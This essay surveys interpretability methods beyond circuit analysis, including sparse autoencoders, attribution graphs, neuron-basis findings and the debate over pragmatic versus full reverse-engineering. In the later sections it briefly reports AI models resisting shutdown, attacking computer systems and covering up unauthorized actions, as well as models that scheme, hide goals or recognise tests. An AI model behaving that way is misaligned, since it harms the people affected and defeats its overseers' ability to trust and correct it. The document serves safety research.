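# Approaches to Understanding Neural Networks Other Than Circuit Analysis

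## The circuit program and what counts as an alternative to it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure and the data but not the weights, and usually nobody can tell from looking at the weights why a network gives the answer it gives. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In the circuit program, one of the field's best-known research programs since 2020, researchers look for the smallest meaningful parts of a network and work out how they connect into algorithms. Other researchers explain networks without building up from such parts. Some of their approaches are older than the circuit program, but most now use its vocabulary.

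### Activations, features and circuits

Much of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), processes them through a stack of layers, and produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. An *activation* is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input position. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the activation at the word "Mary" after the third layer is a list of 768 numbers, and the activation after the fourth layer is a different list. The *residual stream* is the running list of numbers at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory. For example, an early layer can add a signal meaning "this name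 has occurred before" at some word, and a later layer can read that signal.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. A head compares a vector computed at the current position (the query) with a vector computed at each position it can read from (the key). Where the two match well, the head copies a third vector (the value) from that position to the current one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, passing the activation through a set of neurons.

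A *feature* is a property of the input or of the model's internal state that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. In a model trained on Python code, for example, activations might point one way along a direction after a single quotation mark and the opposite way after a double one. Researchers speak of directions rather than neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 connections between meanings.

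*Superposition* is the leading hypothesis about how such neurons arise: a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer and then, in the next, spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, summarise a toy model that isolates the effect. It takes a list of feature values **x**, most of them zero, squeezes it into a shorter list **h**, and tries to recover the original:

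**h** = *W***x**,  **x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which removes small interference between features. Training minimises the sum of *aᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)², where *aᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. When the features are rare enough, the trained *W* represents more of them in **h** than **h** has dimensions.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to undo this packing. It is a small network trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both the approximation error and the amount of feature activity. Given the activation at the second word of "Michael Jordan", it might return one feature for the man, one for basketball, and little else.

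A *circuit* is a set of network components and the connections between them that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, the car detector in InceptionV1 is part of a circuit in which its weights connect it to window detectors at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors at the bottom. Researchers check such explanations with an *intervention*, a change to an activation while the network runs, to see what depends on it. Ablation removes an activation, often by replacing it with its average value, and patching replaces it with a value from another run. For instance, a researcher could record an attention head's output on a sentence about Paul and insert it while the model processes the same sentence about John.

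### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The circuit program takes its premises from three claims that Olah and colleagues made about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, correspond to directions, and allow rigorous study.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which also allow rigorous study.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks ("universality").

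They called all three claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues had stronger evidence for some of their claims than for others. For features, they studied in detail a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at different angles. Images optimised to excite these neurons show curves; the photographs that excite them most contain curves; drawn curves excite them at the expected angle and straight lines do not; and when a photograph is rotated, one neuron stops responding as the neuron for the next angle starts. For circuits, they examined the weights. The connections from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are positive along the shape of a curve, and early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later one. They then used this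 account to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. For universality, they had only what they called anecdotal evidence that curve detectors and one other simple feature appeared in four vision networks. They thought circuit research could continue if this claim were false, though it might then have to study a few important models one at a time.

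The essay makes a further assumption that matters more here than any of the three. Olah and colleagues thought it likely that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. A claim about a circuit is testable, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights, but it covers a tiny part of what a network does. The program therefore relies on this assumption to explain whole models.

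### A worked example: indirect object identification

Two years later, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried this on a language model, GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. The researchers wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) produced this gap.

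Their method, path patching, starts by running the model twice, once on the original sentence and once on a copy with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. They took one head's output from the altered run and inserted it into the original run along chosen paths only, for example straight to the output without passing through any other head. If the gap shrank, the head had been sending needed information along that path. They repeated this for every head and then worked backwards from the output.

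Only a few heads, all in the late layers, had a large direct effect on the output. Three of them attend to "Mary" and copy her name forward, so Wang and colleagues called them *name mover heads*. To check this, they computed what these heads would write if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two *negative name mover heads* instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

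The next step was to ask why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching the paths into their queries revealed four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject), which attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". Patching one step further back revealed *duplicate token heads*, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and *induction heads*, which detect the same repetition with the help of *previous token heads*. Together, these classes of heads carry out a short algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other.

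Wang and colleagues found the seventh class unexpectedly when they knocked out all the name movers at once. The gap fell by only 5% because other heads took over the name movers' function. Adding eight of these *backup name mover heads* brought the circuit to 26 heads.

An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the network actually computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Wang and colleagues measured it by ablating every head outside the circuit, and 87% of the gap survived. They also tested whether the circuit and the whole model respond alike when both lose the same heads. The two responded alike when heads were removed at random or a whole class at a time, but not when a search had picked the heads to expose a difference, and the mismatch then reached 87% of the original gap. So the circuit produces most of the model's behavior on this task, but it is not a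 full account of how the model does the task, and the analysis left out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on spotting repetition, an extra sentence repeating "Mary" should confuse it. With such a sentence, the model favored the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

### Attribution graphs

That circuit depended on hand-written sentence templates and a search fitted to one task. Its parts were whole attention heads, which are much coarser than the features in *Zoom In*. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that turns any single prompt into an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

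First they train a *cross-layer transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLP layers output, and each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP layers gives a "replacement model". In an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt they close the remaining gap by adding the transcoder's errors back in, and they freeze the attention patterns at the values from the original run. After that, the influence of one feature on another is simple arithmetic. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

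*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s*→*t*),

the activity of the source times the weight connecting the two, and the total input to *t* is the sum of the edges that arrive at it. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. Typically it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and all three meet at a feature for saying "DAG".

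Attribution graphs use finer parts, cover the MLP layers, and do not require a new dataset for each task. Because attention is frozen, however, a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it, which the S-inhibition heads did explain in GPT-2 small. A graph also describes a substitute model, so its findings need to be checked in the original. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original model and found that the effects mostly agreed with the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method public, described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output.

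### What makes an approach an alternative

An approach counts as an alternative to the circuit program if its explanations don't have to be built from identified components and their connections, even if circuit researchers can use its results. For example, a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations, may well find a direction that a circuit researcher later uses as a node, but the probe's result holds even if nobody ever maps the circuit.

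Some alternatives to circuit analysis are forms of mechanistic interpretability, and others are not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count an analysis as mechanistic if it engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. Steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to push behaviour towards or away from a concept, can meet both conditions. Steering is still an alternative to circuit analysis because it does not require tracing connections. Tracing a behaviour to the training examples behind it is also an alternative, but it does not meet the conditions for being mechanistic.

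*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction that comes closer. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into components and then investigate what each one does, whereas in concept-based work they start with a concept and look for components that match it. This difference in the direction of inference is useful, but a two-way split has no obvious place for a mathematical theory of learning or a study of training data. The approaches also differ in their *unit of explanation*, the kind of thing an explanation refers to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, since promising results at one level do not show that the phenomenon is organised at that level. The table compares the circuit program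 with seven families of alternatives by direction of inference and unit of explanation, and lists what counts as success for each.

| Approach | Unit of explanation | Direction of inference | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit program | Components and the connections between them | From parts up to behaviour | The behaviour survives without the rest of the network and fails without the circuit |
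| Directions in activation space | A direction that stands for a concept | From a concept to the activations | The direction predicts the concept on new data, or shifts behaviour when added |
| Translation into words | A sentence about an activation | From an activation straight to text | The text agrees with facts about the model that researchers can check separately |
| Hypothesised algorithms | The variables of an algorithm written down in advance | From the algorithm to the network | Swapping a variable's value inside the network changes the output as the algorithm predicts |
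| Mathematical theory | Properties of the data, the architecture and the learning rule | From assumptions, by derivation, to the network | Measurements match the derived result |
| Training history and training data | A stage of learning, or a training example | From the finished model back to its causes | Changing the training changes the behaviour as predicted |
| Behaviour | A regularity in outputs or written reasoning | From many outputs to a general rule | The rule predicts outputs on new inputs |
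| Redesigned networks | A named concept built into the architecture | From the design to the trained model | Correcting the concept corrects the output, at little cost in accuracy |

### Borderline cases

**A sparse autoencoder used only for discovery.** Ameisen and colleagues describe their program as two steps: identify features, then describe the circuits through which they interact. An auditor might take only the first step. She runs a sparse autoencoder on conversations in which a model behaved oddly, lists the features that are more active there than elsewhere, and looks for any she did not expect. She learns what the model represents and where, but not how the features connect, so by the definition she is using an alternative, which belongs with directions in activation space. The same dictionary becomes part of the circuit program once its features are used as nodes in a graph.

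Listing a model's features is different from mapping its circuits, even though features can be components of a circuit, because a list doesn't show how the features work together. The two uses also place different demands on the tool that finds the features. Hu and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. This is a serious problem for a circuit diagram, whose nodes are supposed to be the network's real parts, but a smaller one for an auditor who needs a lead that she can check in other ways.

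**Decomposing weights instead of activations.** Activations are the results of a computation, while the weights do the computing. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore proposed splitting up the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, restates the three requirements: the pieces should sum to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. The newest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices,

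*W* ≈ Σ *U*(*c*)*V*(*c*)ᵀ,

and train a second network to estimate how important each piece *c* is on a given input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. Then they multiply each piece by a mask

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where an adversary picks *r* between 0 and 1 so as to do the most damage. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full. The adversary can remove a piece with importance 0 wholly, partly or not at all, and the output should hardly change.

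The adversary is meant to rule out decompositions that have a separate piece for every training example, each reproducing the right output for that example alone. Such a decomposition would fit perfectly but explain nothing. Requiring unimportant pieces to be harmless in every combination excludes it. The requirement also means that the pieces explaining one input and the pieces explaining another should work together on both, so that explanations of single cases can add up to an explanation of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether their decomposition is robust enough for that. The divergence between the altered and original outputs rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 40.2 after 320 steps.

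This work stays within the circuit program. The parts are new, and some span several attention heads, but Bushnaq and colleagues still draw attribution graphs between them and describe the result as a new kind of "circuit" analysis. They hope to combine small explanations into larger ones until they approach the whole model. Olah and colleagues also hoped to build up explanations this way, but from different parts.

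**Transformers trained to have readable circuits.** In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node ablated to its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model of similar ability. Ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

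The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark and another detects which kind. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, which lets it copy the right kind to the end of the string. A second circuit closes nested lists by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, including in dense models of similar ability.

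Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of dense ones with comparable ability. To get around this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

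Weight-sparse transformers belong to the circuit program rather than the last row of the table, even though they are redesigned networks. The redesign makes circuits smaller and easier to read, but the explanation is still a set of nodes and edges that somebody has traced. In a concept bottleneck model, by contrast, the designer requires every prediction to pass through named concepts, such as the wing colour of a bird. The user can then read and correct those concepts without tracing any connections.

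## Arguments for not building up from circuits, and the replies

The circuit program assumes that claims about a whole model's behaviour can be broken down into claims about circuits. Nobody has yet shown this, and two of the teams that had worked hardest on the program have changed their approach.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). It now works on whatever seems most useful for making artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) go well, and measures its progress on concrete tasks. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's team, which developed attribution graphs, had substantially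 shifted its priorities from the long-term aim of fully decomposing models to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also trying to describe model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal of full understanding in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. Gao argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written in a personal capacity, that the field is making steady progress towards that goal and should keep going.

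The reasons for turning away from circuits, including those of outside critics, amount to an argument with six premises:

1. Circuit methods explain only part of what a network does.
2. Interventions mislead, because other components compensate for what a researcher removes.
3. Several incompatible circuits can pass the same tests.
4. The behaviours that now matter most extend over long reasoning, random sampling and tool use.
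5. Partial understanding is enough for useful work.
6. Time is short.

A reader who accepts all six arguments could still conclude either that researchers should stop building up from circuits or only that more of them should use other approaches.

### 1. Coverage is partial

A sparse autoencoder only approximates an activation, and the error can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed the error as lost computing power. If a researcher replaces a model's residual stream at a single layer with the approximation from one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a linear scale, which makes it look small. On that scale, a rise in loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the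 same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first undoes far more training. Circuits of autoencoder features require autoencoders at several layers at once, which may do further damage. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to get right and that autoencoders could be useful despite the error. By the end of 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw no sign of the error going away.

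Attribution graphs also have gaps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Even with a perfect dictionary of features, the weights between them can be misleading. Features connect through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so the calculated weight between two features can be large even if they never occur together in real text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone reading the weights would mistake it for part of a circuit. It may be possible to filter these weights out, because in an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it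 belonged to the learned circuit or was interference. Turner and colleagues have since scored each weight in a one-layer transformer trained on text by how strongly it affects the output and whether the effect helps.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, believe that better tools alone won't fix circuit analysis. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a kilobyte could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out unusual cases, which is where safety failures often occur. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think interpretability should likewise start from patterns of activity across many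 neurons. They also cite a DeepMind team that spent months in 2023 finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument from size works against a short description of a whole model, but not obviously against a long one that people consult a piece at a time, as programmers do with an operating system. A commenter under Gao's post doubts that such a description would make full understanding possible. The commenter argues that being certain of the answer to even one question about a model requires knowing that no hidden structure elsewhere overturns it, which requires knowing the whole network. If so, circuits can only offer answers that are probably right, as the other approaches do. But the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer has the same limit, because a single direction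 that stands for honesty is a very short description and must also leave out unusual cases.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that interpretability has improved AI systems more often than its critics acknowledge. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

### Readable neurons

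Another reply to the coverage problem is that researchers may not need dictionaries. They turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons looked unreadable. If neurons are readable, they can serve as the parts of a circuit, and using them introduces no approximation error because they are the network's own units.

Several groups reported evidence for this in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

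The boldest claims are in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, a co-author of *Zoom In*. Cammarata now thinks *Zoom In* misread its main example of superposition, the car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1. The spread would count as storage only if later neurons read the combination back out as a car, and none do. Cammarata also blames the messy late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture. With later architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Neurons in smaller versions of the network cover broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together.

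For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, the most generous measure found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Many neurons that look like mixtures may have branched out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single thing.

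*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, provides firmer measurements. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model on every pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which made the task easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. In a stricter test, using the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated roles.

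*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

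Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. In the same article, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main axes of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata expects older architectures to be messy, however, so this result counts less against Cammarata's view. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether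 the results carry over to closed models whose architectures are secret.

If the neuron findings hold up, they help the circuit program more than its rivals. A commenter in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) drew the same lesson from Cammarata's essay, saying that researchers could trace circuits in a raw network without first training transcoders. Researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

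### 2. Other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over. Researchers use the term *self-repair* for cases where later components change what they do after an ablation and restore part of the lost output.

Self-repair matters because ablation is the usual way to find out what a component is for. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, and backup heads add 1.5 points whenever it is missing. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.5, so a researcher would conclude that the head hardly matters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and varied widely from prompt to prompt, and sometimes it more than made up for the loss. Part of the effect arises because a transformer rescales the residual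 stream to a standard size before computing its output. Removing one head's contribution can make the stream smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that is left.

Nanda and colleagues list self-repair among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still looks far off. The commenter who doubts full understanding has become less optimistic about getting robust answers from circuits in practice, partly because of self-repair and heads that lower the score of the right answer.

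Researchers can partly avoid this problem by holding later components at their original values while they change a head, so that those components can't compensate. Wang and colleagues did this when they patched only the direct path to the output. Researchers calculate the influences in an attribution graph from weights and activity, so they need ablation only to check the graph in the original model. The problem also affects methods other than circuit analysis. Researchers who remove a direction from the activations, or swap the value of a variable in a hypothesised algorithm, also assume that the rest of the network won't compensate.

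### 3. More than one circuit fits

Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. It might compute

(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*),

or it might compute

(*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*).

The outputs are identical, but the intermediate steps differ, and a researcher trying to understand how the network works wants to know which steps it takes.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks of this kind, which were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation and check each one against the standards that circuit researchers use. They first looked for parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour, then asked what those parts compute. Many different circuits passed, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. They also tried starting with an algorithm and searching the network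 for places that could implement it. Several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a successful test as proof of having found the mechanism. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict what the network will do, since explanations that pass the same tests may well make the same predictions. It is also unclear how far the result extends to large models. They have to handle far more varied inputs than a Boolean function does, which might rule out more of the candidate explanations, but they also contain many more possible circuits, which might offset this.

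Stricter tests could rule out some of the candidates. Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests proposed so far, which is why researchers use weaker ones, but thinks the field should reward people for moving to harder tests. However, part of the trouble may be that the concept of a circuit is vague. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear account of what computation in a neural network consists of, and therefore of where one circuit ends and another begins. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raises the related possibility that every small region of the data has a good mechanistic explanation but no single explanation holds for all of it.

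### 4. Behaviour extends beyond a single pass

A circuit normally describes one forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A model that reasons before it answers may run thousands of passes. After each one it picks the next token partly at random, and that token becomes part of the input to the next pass. If the model is working as an agent, the results of its tool calls also enter the text. To explain why such a model inserted a security hole into a program, a circuit researcher would need a long chain of circuits, with a random choice between each one and the next. Nanda and colleagues point out that standard methods often fail here, because gradient-based methods, which track how a small change in one number affects another, can't follow an influence through a random choice.

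A project they supervised shows what an explanation at a larger scale might look like, one that explains something about thousands of passes without describing a circuit in any of them. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model's predictions with those of its base model, token by token, and found that the two mostly agreed. The big differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the model backtracks, beginning with "Wait". When the base model was given the "Wait", it could continue reasonably well. So perhaps the base model could already backtrack and had only to learn when. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, at which point a steering vector pushed the base model to do so. The hybrid recovered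 a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Single forward passes still matter, even when a behaviour spans many of them. Lindsey reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down, so more of the reasoning happens inside the network, where people can't read it. This is a reason to study the network's internals, though not necessarily its circuits, since the remedy Lindsey describes is to monitor activations directly.

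### 5. Partial understanding is useful

DeepMind's favourite example is from Anthropic, where researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise tests before its release by subtracting a steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues stress that the researchers had only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model.

DeepMind's team has a method for cases like this one. The team starts with a goal that nobody can test yet, such as finding hidden goals in future AI systems, and calls it a North Star. It then looks for a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For hidden goals, one group of researchers can train a model organism with a secret goal and ask a second group to discover it. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince a researcher that the team had made progress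 towards the North Star. But a proxy task can still mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every carefully planned deception.

The team came to value proxy tasks after a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024 it tried to reduce their approximation error without using more features, but had no idea how much a given reduction mattered. Nanda, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, admits to learning little in that time. The team learned more when it used autoencoders on actual tasks. The autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods, but they were good at finding things that nobody had thought to look for.

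Under the team's rule of *method minimalism*, researchers start with the simplest tools that might work, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the chain of thought, and try something more elaborate only after those fail. For instance, when the model Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, the team found the cause by reading its reasoning and rewording the prompt. The rule still allows circuit analysis, and Nanda and colleagues regard attribution graphs as a standard tool for a team that already has transcoders for its model.

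Gao replies that partial understanding is brittle. He compares circuit analysis to a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, whereas each print statement gives a programmer only a little information. Gao thinks circuits matter most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model might be behaving well only because it is scheming. AGI will also probably differ a lot from today's models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of seeing when it is about to stop working. A commenter adds that if developers select models by a warning signal read from activations, they will also be selecting for models in which that signal fails.

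Gao thinks that circuit research can also meet the demand for feedback. In one test, researchers replace a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations of its features and measure how much worse the model performs. In another, causal scrubbing, they swap activations between inputs wherever the proposed circuit implies that this should make no difference. Gao also sees progress toward smaller circuits. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads with 64 channels each, while weight-sparse transformers do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because those models were trained from scratch to be readable.

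The two sides disagree about how to judge such progress. Nanda and colleagues want to judge reverse-engineering by its payoff on tasks, like any other method. This could discourage work aimed at understanding altogether. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it, and if both are judged by the same score, a project that explains how a model represents something but doesn't improve the score will look like a failure. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that a proxy task can itself test understanding, and that the task can be as simple as checking a falsifiable prediction that follows from the explanation. But Lindsey, whose audits they admire, told them that objective tasks are useful for checking a finding and not much help in reaching it.

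### 6. Time is short

Nanda and colleagues want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. They would work in much the same way if AGI were twenty years away, because they think regular feedback speeds up research. Lindsey's reasons are more immediate. AI systems, including Claude, have already attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and someone needs to find out why.

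How much this counts against circuit analysis depends on how long the analysis would take. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and expects studying it to teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. That sounds slow, but the commenter who worries about warning signals also thinks AGI may well be more than a few years away, and that AI could do much of the interpretability work in the meantime. Tigges and colleagues already have agents running experiments on neurons. If AI brings AGI closer by speeding up research, it could also speed up reverse-engineering, so it is unclear whether reverse-engineering would finish before AGI arrives.

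The field would also suffer if everyone moved away from circuits at once. One commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* feared that the next generation of safety researchers would give up on scientific breakthroughs before they knew what they were giving up. Another replied that some people simply believe more modest work can substantially reduce AI risk.

### Leaving circuits or adding to them

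Partial coverage and non-uniqueness are the two premises that could justify leaving circuits. If no usable description of a large model is faithful, or if many different circuits can pass every test, then collecting more circuits won't explain the whole model. Nobody has shown either for large models. The neuron findings weaken the argument from approximation error, and the evidence on uniqueness comes from toy networks. Non-uniqueness also wouldn't be a reason to switch to hypothesised algorithms, which failed the same tests. It would favour approaches that involve weaker claims, such as those that only predict behaviour.

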